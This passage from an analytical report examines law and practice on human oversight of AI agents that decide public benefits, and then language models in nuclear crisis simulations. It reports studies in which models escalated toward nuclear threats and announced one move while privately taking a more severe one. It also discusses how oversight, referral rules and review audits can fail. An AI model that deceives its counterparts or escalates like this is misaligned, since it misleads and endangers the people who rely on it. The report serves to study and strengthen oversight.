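Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets authorities fully automate an administrative decision only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement over how to apply a vague legal term. A fixed fee for a late registration could qualify, but a hardship payment that officials "may" grant could not, because "may" gives them discretion.

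The section predates the spread of language models, but it doesn't mention any particular technology. An AI agent could read documents and establish facts for a decision that the law fully determines. It is harder to say whether an agent should also classify unclear facts, because deciding that a room with a kitchen counts as a new home can affect the homeowner as much as any open exercise of discretion.

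Decisions about German benefits mostly follow a separate rule in the Social Code. An office may automate a decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The office must consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would not have found. The rule gives offices more freedom than section 35a because it requires no further legal permission and doesn't expressly exclude discretionary decisions.

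In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. In 1998, this mostly meant being responsible for software with fixed rules. Officials responsible for an AI agent have a much harder job, because they can't list in advance what it will do.

France allows automated administrative decisions too, but its Constitutional Council set limits in 2018. Officials must be able to explain in detail to the person concerned how the system reached its result. The government therefore can't rely solely on algorithms that revise their own rules without its control and approval. It also can't decide an administrative appeal by algorithm alone. An office that relied on a large language model alone to make decisions would find it difficult to explain them in that detail, even if the model didn't change after release.

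### New dates and a proposed change

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

The duties for high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive purposes, including benefits, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the new date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. AI used as a safety component in regulated products has until August 2028, a year longer than before. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the omnibus delayed, but it covers only high-risk systems, so claimants probably can't rely on it before December 2027 either. Some may have to wait much longer, because the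 2024 Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

The European Union says the delay was needed because technical standards and national supervisory bodies weren't ready. The amendment also softens a general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need training under Article 26, but staff who use other systems, which may include a permit agent, lose some protection.

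Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only bought the EU more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Claimants have the opposite reason to be disappointed, since governments can introduce agents for sixteen more months without having to meet Article 14.

A second proposal, often called the data omnibus, would amend the GDPR. The Commission's November 2025 version rewrote Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of a right not to be subject to them. An early draft from the Council of the EU dropped this change, which the digital rights group EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's later draft from June, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would again amend Article 22 but keep it as a right.

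The June draft did change the exception for contracts, so that a company could call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would matter to loan applicants, but much less to benefit claimants, because a benefits office relies on a law instead of a contract. The draft also left the gap in the minimum safeguards, which would still apply only to decisions based on a contract or consent.

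Member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament should settle its own in February, and the two can then negotiate (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Article 22 still applies unchanged until they agree on a final text.

### One family's benefit in three countries

For example, an agent ended a family's benefit because the father received back pay in March. Under the law, the office "may" spread the money over earlier months, but no caseworker looked at the file.

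In Germany, the office would need to show that there was no reason for an official to handle the case. The word "may" is a good reason to involve an official, because somebody has to choose whether to spread the pay. The sudden rise in income is another. The family could argue that the automated decision was unlawful simply because no official handled the case. Its argument would be even stronger under section 35a, which expressly rules out automating discretionary decisions, but that section doesn't govern ordinary social benefits.

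If the father had told the office about the back pay, the office would have had to consider it. But it might not have asked him. German social law normally requires a hearing before an unfavourable decision but lets offices skip it when they adjust an income-dependent benefit to changed circumstances. The family could then object and go to the social courts. If a caseworker had approved the agent's letter in a few seconds, the family could cite the SCHUFA ruling to argue that the agent had still made the decision.

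In Britain, the office could lawfully let the agent decide, provided the file contained no sensitive data. It would have to tell the family about the decision, and they could demand that a person reconsider it. That person would probably correct the mistake once the father explained his payslip. But the safeguards don't require the office to keep paying in the meantime, and they help only a family that understands the notice and replies to it.

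British administrative law offers another argument. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the House of Lords held that a public body may adopt a policy for using its discretion but must remain willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. If an office has discretion to spread back pay, an agent that never does so, whatever the claimant writes, would effectively remove that discretion. A court could find this unlawful even if the office had met every data protection safeguard. The same would apply to a caseworker who followed such a policy.

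In Canada, if a federal department paid the benefit, the human involvement required would depend on the impact level. Losing one month's payment that the department can later restore looks like Level II, so the agent could decide alone. Losing a home as a result looks like Level III, so an official would have to make the final decision before the benefit ended. The department has to predict which outcome is more likely before it knows anything about this family. Even at Level II, the family would be entitled to an explanation and to information about how to appeal.

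The timing of human involvement matters most to the family. Canada's Level III guarantees human involvement before the money stops, and German law probably requires the same. Britain's safeguards guarantee it only afterwards, on request.

### National security, defence and foreign affairs

The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and its rules on automated decisions reflect this. The GDPR excludes activities outside EU law and member states' work under the common foreign and security policy. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor uses them. Because the use must be exclusive, a ministry that uses the same system to search for spies and to assess visa applications must still follow the Act in its visa work.

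A government also can't avoid EU law just by citing national security. The Court of Justice held in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) that EU privacy rules applied when governments required telephone and internet companies to keep customer data, even though the purpose was national security. So the exemptions are narrower than they first appear, although officials can keep much of the relevant evidence secret.

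Britain allows an exemption from most data protection rights, including those on automated decisions, when national security or defence requires it. A certificate signed by a minister is conclusive evidence that the exemption is needed, though people directly affected by the certificate can challenge it before a tribunal.

In the United States, M-25-21 doesn't apply to AI within a national security system. The legal definition includes systems for intelligence and military command, as well as those that handle information classified "in the interest of national defense or foreign policy". The memorandum covers StateChat because it handles unclassified information, but it doesn't cover the State Department's classified tools, including any that diplomats might use in a serious crisis. American administrative law also exempts military and foreign affairs functions from its usual procedures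 for public comment and formal hearings.

Removing all these exemptions would still leave most of foreign policy uncovered. The rules on automated decisions protect individuals, such as a claimant or a loan applicant, while a diplomatic decision usually concerns another state. Under EU law, a foreign ministry's work divides roughly as follows:

| Task | Do the EU's rules on human involvement apply? |
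| --- | --- |
| Refusing a visa | Yes, under the GDPR if a machine decides alone, and under the AI Act from December 2027 |
| Deciding which diplomats to promote | Yes, for the same reasons, since employment is also a high-risk purpose |
| Putting a named person under EU sanctions | Only partly, but the person can challenge the evidence in the EU's courts |
| Preparing a position for trade talks | No, because the work isn't a decision about an individual or a listed high-risk purpose |
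| Choosing a reply to a neighbour's troop movements | No, for the same reason, and the national security exemption may apply as well |

The Act doesn't exempt foreign affairs as such, but the document search tools at the German Federal Foreign Office don't meet the conditions for its human oversight duties. Neither the diplomat who chose between three forms of pressure nor the minister would have a legal right to a fuller list of options.

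Courts are unlikely to require human involvement in diplomatic decisions where existing law does not. Judges in many countries hesitate to review such decisions, and few people could show that a badly chosen warning to another government had violated their own rights.

In foreign policy, the main legal requirements for human involvement concern who may formally act for a state, apart from separate commitments on nuclear weapons and military AI. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a person represents a state in concluding a treaty if they hold the right office or carry the proper authorisation. National constitutions often also require a parliamentary vote. An AI agent can't sign a treaty under these rules, but it could draft the text, suggest the concessions and write the briefing that the foreign minister reads before signing.

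## Which arrangements could keep people in charge of public services?

Laws on automated decisions often require an agency to have a person oversee an AI system, but they rarely require evidence that the person can do the job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that this omission is itself harmful. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines, court rulings and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven call for meaningful human input. Most of the research he reviewed suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies require.

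A promise of human review can lead people to accept a bad system. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as its score didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it is never allowed to change a sentence, and that a court that distrusts a score shouldn't let judges see it.

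The promise also shifts blame to lower-level staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, and the department disciplined them. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible than the detectives, because they chose the system.

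He would require agencies to justify a system before they adopt it for high-stakes decisions. An agency would publish a report explaining why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that people can oversee it. The evidence would come from experiments, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the officials who would use the system. If the experiments didn't show that the system improves people's decisions, the agency couldn't adopt it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report.

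Green's evidence comes largely from risk scores, and newer systems may do better. In the Los Angeles court experiment, law students reviewed cases more accurately with a language model's help, so a system can pass the kind of test he proposes. His rule also puts the whole burden of proof on the new system, so an agency whose caseworkers make many mistakes can carry on as before while claimants wait months for a decision. It would be fairer to measure the existing process in the same experiment, which an agency has to do anyway to find out whether the new system is an improvement.

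An agency's tests could include eight arrangements. Some have been routine for decades with human officials or simpler software, but there is little experience of using any of them with AI agents. The American Planning Association describes most current deployments of agents as experimental or narrow in scope.

| Arrangement | How far anyone has tried it |
| --- | --- |
| Sorting decisions by stakes and reversibility | In use, for example in Canada's federal government |
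| Review by exception | In use with simpler software; a proposal for agents that decide benefits |
| A human judgement before the AI's | Laboratory experiments |
| AI that checks officials' work | Risk scores in use; AI that points to specific mistakes only simulated |
| Narrow permissions, logs and a named owner | Ordinary practice in IT; pilots with agents |
| Reasons, public participation and appeal | In use for human decisions; public comment on an agent's instructions mostly on paper |
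| Audits, planted test cases and override rates | Audits and override counts in use; planted cases on paper for benefits |
| Staff who can work without the system, with power to suspend it | Official guidance; largely on paper for agents |

### Decisions that stay with people

Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, accepts that people can't continuously watch everything agents do once there are many of them. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) therefore advises organisations to consider which actions an agent can take, whether anyone can reverse them and how independently the agent works. It also advises them to have a person approve high-stakes or irreversible actions.

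It makes sense to sort an agent's separate actions, as well as the final decision, by how much harm they could do and whether it could be undone. Asking a father for a payslip does little harm, even if the request is unnecessary. Stopping his family's benefit can make them lose their home, and repaying the money later won't get it back. The permit agent's letters couldn't be taken back either, even though they were routine.

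Green sorts decisions differently, by how much discretion they need and how far the algorithm deserves trust. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would rely mainly on the algorithm. He warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, people decide by default, and the algorithm takes part only if research shows that it helps.

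His grid is harder to apply to agents. He assumes algorithms follow fixed rules and can't adapt to unusual circumstances, whereas an agent can read a letter about a sick child and take it into account. But his standard of trust also includes access to a system's source code and training data, which suppliers of commercial language models rarely give. Under a strict reading, a benefits office could use most of today's agents only where research showed they improved its caseworkers' decisions.

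Somebody also has to decide which decisions are minor, and a department that wants to save money has a reason to put its own in that category. American administrative law offers one answer, according to *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*. When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be very explicit if the question is of major importance. By analogy, a parliament could list the decisions that no ministry may hand to an AI agent, such as ending a family's only income.

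One simple arrangement would let an agent award benefits but never refuse or end them. This would spare families the worst mistakes and still speed up most awards. Staff would have to spend time on every refusal, and refusals would take longer than awards. Wrong awards can also harm people. The Dutch and Australian scandals were both about governments reclaiming money that people had often already spent. The office would therefore have to give up its claim to money that its agent paid out by mistake.

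### Sending only unusual cases to a person

Some reformers want officials to handle far fewer cases themselves. *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from a government technology centre in Berlin, describes a future in which agents process routine benefit claims from start to finish with over 97% accuracy and explain each decision in plain language. Human experts would handle only the most complex or novel cases. Other officials would supervise the agents and set their targets, such as approving 90% of building permits within ten days.

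The plan would speed up decisions and give experts more time for the families who need it. Ilves and colleagues ask whether, in some fields, a government should have to justify human review rather than its absence. They also ask whether a "right to a human" should come with a longer wait or a cost, to prevent overuse. They leave both questions open, describe their paper as a starting point, and exclude AI safety and regulation from its scope. An accuracy of 97% would still mean up to 30 wrong decisions in every 1,000, and the plan protects the families affected only if the agent can identify which cases it has got wrong.

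*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that. The study used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. It compared eight ways of setting up the task, which differed in, for example, whether the instructions included examples or asked the model to reason first. All eight were about equally accurate, matching human coders' labels for 68% to 70% of the questions, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels under different set-ups.

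Yorke then applied one referral rule to all eight set-ups. The software extracted a score from the model's output, and any answer that scored below 0.99 would go to a person. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the answers, depending on the set-up. In an office with 10,000 cases, the same written policy would send between 90 and 4,100 files to human review, with nearly the same accuracy.

In the set-up that flagged 0.9%, the model reasoned before it answered, and the software may have read the score before the model reached its answer. The low figure may therefore be due to a measurement error rather than an overconfident model. This is still a risk for a benefits office, which could buy a system with the same fault and see only that it flagged very few cases for review.

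Another common idea is to run several versions of an agent and refer the cases on which they disagree to a person. In Yorke's data, this would have referred 291 of 1,199 questions. It would not have referred another 191, on which all eight set-ups gave the same label and the human coders had chosen a different one. Those 191 make up about half of the standard set-up's disagreements with the coders. The coders may have been wrong about some of them, but versions of the same model tend to share mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence that their answer is right.

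Sorting parliamentary questions is much simpler than deciding a claim, and Yorke didn't test whether reviewers would have corrected anything. The experiment still shows that a referral rule needs its own test, on the exact version of the agent that the office will use and again after every change. The office should also send people a random sample of the cases that the agent classifies as ordinary. If 100 of 10,000 such cases are wrong, a sample of 500 will contain about five mistakes, enough to reveal a problem. The other roughly 95 families would still be left without help.

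### Asking for the person's view first

If a caseworker writes down her own conclusion before she sees the agent's, she has to think the case through herself. Green lists this among the more promising ways to improve human oversight and cites experiments in which it helped. He considers it worth further study, and those experiments took place outside benefits offices.

Recording their own answer first doesn't always stop people from following bad advice. The physicians who answered medical questions before seeing a language model's advice still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong. But if caseworkers drop their own view in nine out of ten disagreements, the record lets their manager see this and check how often their first answer was right.

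This practice takes up most of the time that the agent was supposed to save, because the caseworker has to work through the whole file. An office could limit it to refusals, or to a random tenth of its cases. To form an independent view, the caseworker needs to start with the payslips and whatever the father has written about them, rather than the agent's summary.

### AI that checks officials' work

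An office can also have caseworkers make decisions and an AI system check them for mistakes before they take effect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this for SNAP, the American programme that helps poor households buy food. States have a new reason to reduce errors, because from October 2027, unless Congress postpones the change, a state with a payment error rate of 6% or more must pay at least 5% of the benefits itself. This could cost some states over a billion dollars a year.

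Many states already use statistical models to choose which cases an experienced colleague should double-check. These models estimate how likely a file is to contain an error, but don't identify where the error might be. In the simulation, a language model compares the documents with what the caseworker entered and flags a specific discrepancy, such as wages that don't match the payslip. The reviewer confirms or dismisses the flag, and real errors go back to the caseworker.

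Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6% threshold, flags alone brought 19 below it, risk scores alone brought 25, and using both brought 26. In the typical jurisdiction where both methods got below the threshold, reviewing by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as the combination.

Chohlas-Wood did not test a real AI system, so these results depend on assumptions. The imaginary system catches 80% of the errors visible in the documents, and 80% of its flags are right. A reviewer needs five minutes per flag and corrects 80% of the real errors. Without a flag, checking one part of a file takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. In an hour, a reviewer with flags corrects nearly eight errors, while one without them could fix errors in at most three parts of a file, even if every part checked contained one. The combination remained cheaper in most places when Chohlas-Wood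 varied the assumptions one at a time, but only a trial can show whether the assumptions are realistic.

Under this arrangement, a person makes the first judgement, which would suit an office whose main problem is careless data entry. It works less well against errors that leave no trace in the file, such as a job that nobody reported. Reviewers in the simulation also look only at the flagged problem, so a flag about rent could draw their attention away from a mistake about wages in the same file.

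The target creates a further risk for claimants. The error rate counts overpayments and underpayments in a sample of households that receive benefits, so it misses families the office wrongly turned away. A state could improve its rate by demanding more documents until people with irregular wages give up. Chohlas-Wood recommends that trials also measure delays, paperwork and access to the correct benefit.

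### Limits that don't depend on attention

Limits on an agent's access still work when human reviewers are tired. An agent that can read wage records and draft letters but has no access to the payment system can't stop a family's benefit. IMDA recommends limiting which tools and systems each agent can use, recording what it does, and giving it its own identity so that the organisation can trace its actions.

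CDO Magazine, a trade publication for data managers, describes another barrier from pilots in American government. A layer of fixed rules between the agent and the official record rejects any action that would break a law, a policy or a budget limit. The Dutch benefits agency often stopped payments without sending the reminder that the law required, and a fixed rule could have blocked each stop until the file contained one. But the barrier would not catch the mistake about the father's back pay, because ending a benefit when income passes the limit looks lawful.

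The Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, has published the *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) for state and local agencies. It is based on four principles: define a clear purpose and measure success, provide oversight and ownership, minimise known risks, and keep an accessible audit trail. The guide is for teams that build agents for people who aren't experts, such as a tool that helps residents apply for benefits. It doesn't cover agencies that buy a commercial assistant for all their staff. Cressman concedes that small teams may not be able to meet every goal, and asks them to write down what they left out, why, and how they plan to fix it.

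Good records are most useful after somebody finds a mistake. Once one family proves that the agent misread its back pay, the office can search the logs for every other family whose income jumped for a single month and correct those cases together. But the logs contain sensitive information about poor families, and somebody has to read them. A named owner also needs real power, as Schmitz and Bryson argue, because otherwise the public only learns whom to blame.

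### Reasons, public comment and appeal

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* explains that American judges know less than the agencies they review, so they compensate by checking the process. They ask whether the agency considered all the evidence, whether it gave reasons, and whether those were its true reasons or a justification it made up later. The paper is a preliminary sketch about using AI to govern AI, but the same checks could apply to an AI agent that decides benefits.

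An agent can easily write a plausible reason for a decision, but it is harder to know whether that reason is the true one. Agents are easier to test than officials in one respect, because an office can repeat the decision with a fact changed. If a letter says that a family lost its benefit because of the father's March pay, the office can give the agent the same file with his usual pay for March. If the agent still ends the benefit, the letter left something out. The office should repeat the test several times, since Yorke found that 5.4% of the questions changed label at least once when the same set-up ran five times.

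Public participation could catch mistakes before they affect anyone. When American federal agencies write a regulation, they normally have to publish a draft, accept comments and explain how they considered them. Green wants to extend this procedure to algorithms. For local government, his model is a 2018 ordinance from Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report, discuss it at an open meeting and get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

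A benefits office could also publish its agent's draft instructions for comment. If the draft says to count all income in the month it arrives, a welfare adviser or a seasonal worker will probably object within days. But consultation takes months, and an office may want to change its instructions every week. It would have to reserve consultation for changes that affect who gets money. Organised groups are also more likely to comment than a parent with two jobs.

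Appeals are the oldest safeguard, but under Robodebt even successful ones left the rule in place. An appeal does more good if the person who hears it can change the result and if the office searches its logs for similar cases after every success. A family without savings also needs payments to continue until the appeal is decided, which means the state loses some money on appeals that fail. Ilves and colleagues raise the possibility of charging for access to a person, which would save money but deter the poorest claimants first.

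### Testing the reviewers

An office that relies on human approval should check whether the people approving decisions are exercising judgment. IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight, including how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. Green suggests comparing overrides across racial groups, since officials may be more generous to some claimants than to others.

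Override rates are easy to collect but can be misleading. Some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that staff aren't really deciding, which might lead managers to demand more disagreement. Green objects that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs many overrides. Some agencies instead discourage overrides. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses a risk score to screen reports of child neglect, requires written reasons and a supervisor's approval for certain overrides. This deters careless overrides but also makes it easier for staff to agree with the score. An office that wants honest answers should ask staff for a short reason whether they agree or override.

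Planted test cases measure reviewers' attention more directly. The office adds files with known mistakes to the ordinary queue, makes sure the mistakes never take effect, and counts how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If the office also checks how often reviewers overturn correct decisions, it can tell whether review reduces errors or adds to them.

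Small tests prove little about individuals. If a caseworker catches 10 of 20 planted mistakes, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. If the whole office catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 40% to 60%. It is therefore better to use the results to judge the workload and the software than to punish particular people. The planted mistakes must also resemble the agent's real ones. A reviewer who spots every misspelt name may still miss the back pay problem, and an office can't plant that problem if it doesn't know about it.

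Finding unknown mistakes takes a more thorough audit, like the one American states already run for SNAP, the food assistance program. Every month, state auditors take a random sample of households, re-examine their files, interview the recipients again and collect new information. The interviews can reveal facts that no document in the file shows. Auditing every case this way would be far too expensive. A benefits office using this method would also have to include people it had refused in the sample.

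### Staff who can take the work back

The power to stop an agent is of little use if nobody else can do its work. Suppose an office handles 10,000 claims a month, of which the agent decides 9,000 and caseworkers decide 1,000. If the office suspends the agent for a month, the backlog equals nine months of the caseworkers' normal output. A manager who knows this will hesitate to suspend the agent, even with good evidence that something is wrong.

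IMDA warns that an organisation may be unable to keep operating if its staff lose their basic skills, and recommends training to maintain them. One practical way to do this is to have caseworkers decide a random share of complete cases without the agent. This keeps them in practice and gives the office decisions to compare with the agent's. It costs money and also raises a moral problem, because if the agent is better, the families whose cases go to caseworkers get worse decisions for the benefit of the others.

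Overseeing AI also has to be bearable for the people who do it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests, with 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. They wanted a clear role, some insight into how the system worked, a meaningful part in the process, and contact with other overseers. The study was small and concerned grading, but a benefits office that gives its staff only an approval button should expect the same frustration.

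The person with the power to suspend an agent should have no personal stake in keeping it running. Ministers in the UAE, whose assessments depend partly on how quickly they adopt AI, are poorly placed to switch an agent off. An auditor or ombudsman would be more independent, though slower to notice a problem. The office also needs a rule for what happens during a suspension. If current payments continue until a person has looked at the case, suspending the agent does not harm existing recipients, but new applicants still have to wait.

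### A design for ending a benefit

No agency is known to have combined all eight arrangements. For a decision to end a benefit, they could fit together like this:

1. Before launch, the ministry publishes the agent's instructions for comment and tests caseworkers with and without the agent on real files. Parliament approves the use, on condition that only a person may end a benefit.
2. The agent can read wage records and write to families. It has no access to the payment system.
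3. When income passes the limit, the agent asks the family to explain the change. Payments continue.
4. A caseworker reads the payslips and the family's answer and records her own view. Only then does she see the agent's.
5. If the two disagree, a second official decides.
6. Fixed rules block the decision unless the file contains a notice to the family, enough time to reply, and the name of the official who decided.
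7. The family receives the reasons and can appeal to somebody else who can change the result. Payments continue until then.
8. Auditors plant test files and re-examine a random sample of cases, including some in which the agent saw no problem. Caseworkers handle some cases entirely by hand, and an independent official can suspend the agent.

The family with the back pay would very likely keep its benefit. The father would explain the March payment when the agent asked, and if he didn't, the caseworker would have a good chance of noticing the jump herself. But at 45 minutes per case, reviewing 1,000 proposals to end a benefit would take 750 hours, compared with 20 hours for an official who approves one every 72 seconds. An office could find the time only by leaving simpler work, such as changes of address, almost entirely to the agent. Under pressure to save money, it would probably cut the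 45 minutes first. The caseworker could then go back to approving what she was shown, even with the rest of the design in place.

Some families would still lose out. A mother who is in hospital or can't read the letter may never answer the agent's question or file an appeal, and her silence will look like an admission. The caseworker could telephone her, but somebody has to give the caseworker time and a reason to call.

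The agent also chooses which families to question. If it questions immigrant families more often than others, much as the Dutch risk model singled out people without Dutch nationality, the pattern could be unfair even if each decision to end benefits is correct. Reviewing those decisions one at a time wouldn't reveal this, so auditors would have to compare the families the agent questioned with those it left alone. That comparison would still miss people who never applied because the forms or the questions put them off.

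A mistake that everybody shares would pass every check. If the ministry misreads the law on back pay, the agent's instructions, the caseworkers' training, the fixed rules and the answers to the planted cases will all contain the same misreading. The Dutch "all or nothing" rule survived for years this way. Public comment might expose such a mistake, but only if the ministry is willing to listen.

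## What do tests show about language models as foreign policy advisers?

Serious international crises are too rare for a foreign ministry to test an AI agent on past cases, so researchers test language models on invented ones. They have found that a model's advice can vary sharply with the wording of the question, the country it advises and chance. One model that often resorted to nuclear weapons in a game almost never recommended using them when researchers only asked for its advice. None of these tests measured whether the advice would change a real leader's decision.

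### How a crisis simulation works

In a crisis simulation, each player acts as a government or its leader. Researchers describe a dispute, and the players choose an action each turn. The possible actions are often ranked from concessions to all-out war, so researchers can measure escalation, a move to a more severe form of conflict. Language models can play every role, which lets researchers run many more games than people would have time for.

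The ladder in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) has 30 options, adapted from one that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. These are some of them:

| Points | Option |
| --- | --- |
| −95 | Surrender completely |
| −15 | Stop military activity and propose a ceasefire |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 20 | Impose limited sanctions |
| 80 | Launch a full-scale conventional assault |
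| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Strike a military target with a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon |
| 850 | Threaten major cities with nuclear attack |
| 1000 | Attack the capital and population centres with nuclear weapons |

The models receive the descriptions but not the points. Two nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta, move at the same time, and the side with the more forceful move gains territory. The wider the gap in force, the more it gains. For example, if Beta launches an assault, it gains more territory when Alpha proposes a ceasefire than when Alpha imposes sanctions. A side wins by getting far enough ahead or by being ahead when time runs out.

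### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models from the time of GPT-4. Eight AI "nation agents" responded to one another over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 options (*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. All five models escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

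The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The study's wording, which Touchent (2026) quotes in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, is more cautious, stating that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and changed significantly with the scenario.

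### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair met six times, and each model played one game against itself. The games used seven scenarios. In one, allies are watching to see whether the leader backs down, and in another, there are intelligence reports that the opponent is about to launch a nuclear strike.

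Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then publicly signaled its next move and chose a private action, which didn't have to match the signal. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its milder moves, which made it look reliable. In 60% to 70% of its more severe moves, it went further than it had announced. Gemini's actions matched its signals only about half the time.

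Eight of the 30 options are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in any game, even when it was losing. The mildest move the models chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of all moves. When the models de-escalated, they used less violence but never accommodated the opponent or withdrew. Threats rarely made an opponent back down. After a nuclear-level move, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

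Payne suggests that training may make models unable to concede, or that they act as if any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, a concession gained no territory unless the opponent conceded even more, and the models could see the territory shift after each turn. No outcome left both sides better off, whereas a negotiated settlement might.

Nine games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns, while 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The deadlines reversed the results:

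| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint, and its opponents learned to take advantage of this. With a deadline, it often waited and then escalated suddenly. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and predicted that GPT-5.2 might give in. GPT-5.2 then threatened to attack major cities and won.

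So a ministry that tests a model without time pressure can't assume that it will be as restrained with a deadline. But these percentages come from only four to eight games each, and the games with deadlines also had different stories. These included the expected nuclear strike and a plot to overthrow the government, either of which might have made a model more aggressive by itself. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

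The study's best-known figure is that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear weapons. That probably overstates their use, because it seems to count every move at 450 points or more, and two of the options above that level are only threats. It is also not entirely clear how many of these moves the models chose. Whenever a model made a nuclear-level move, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an "accident" would push it one to three steps up the escalation ladder. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that accidents could only escalate the conflict. Three games reached full nuclear war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe move that an accident then escalated, and in the third, Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately.

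Newer models have since replaced all three, so the win rates are of little use for choosing a model today.

### When the model only gives advice

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a role closer to advising a leader than to playing one. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis. Eight models recommended a course of action for a named country, and each answered every question five times, with the options in a different order each time. In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening force or using force, and the force could be conventional or nuclear.

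The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers. GPT-5.2 took part in both this benchmark and Payne's test, where it reached at least the level of a tactical nuclear strike in every game with a deadline. One explanation for the difference is that in the benchmark it had no opponent to beat and no territory to lose.

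The same model often gave different advice when asked the same question again. When a crisis question was repeated, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. For 24% of the questions, a model sometimes recommended a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. An official who asked only once would not see that the advice varied.

Advice also depended on which country was deciding. For North Korea, 31% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or strike, compared with 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and models often mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

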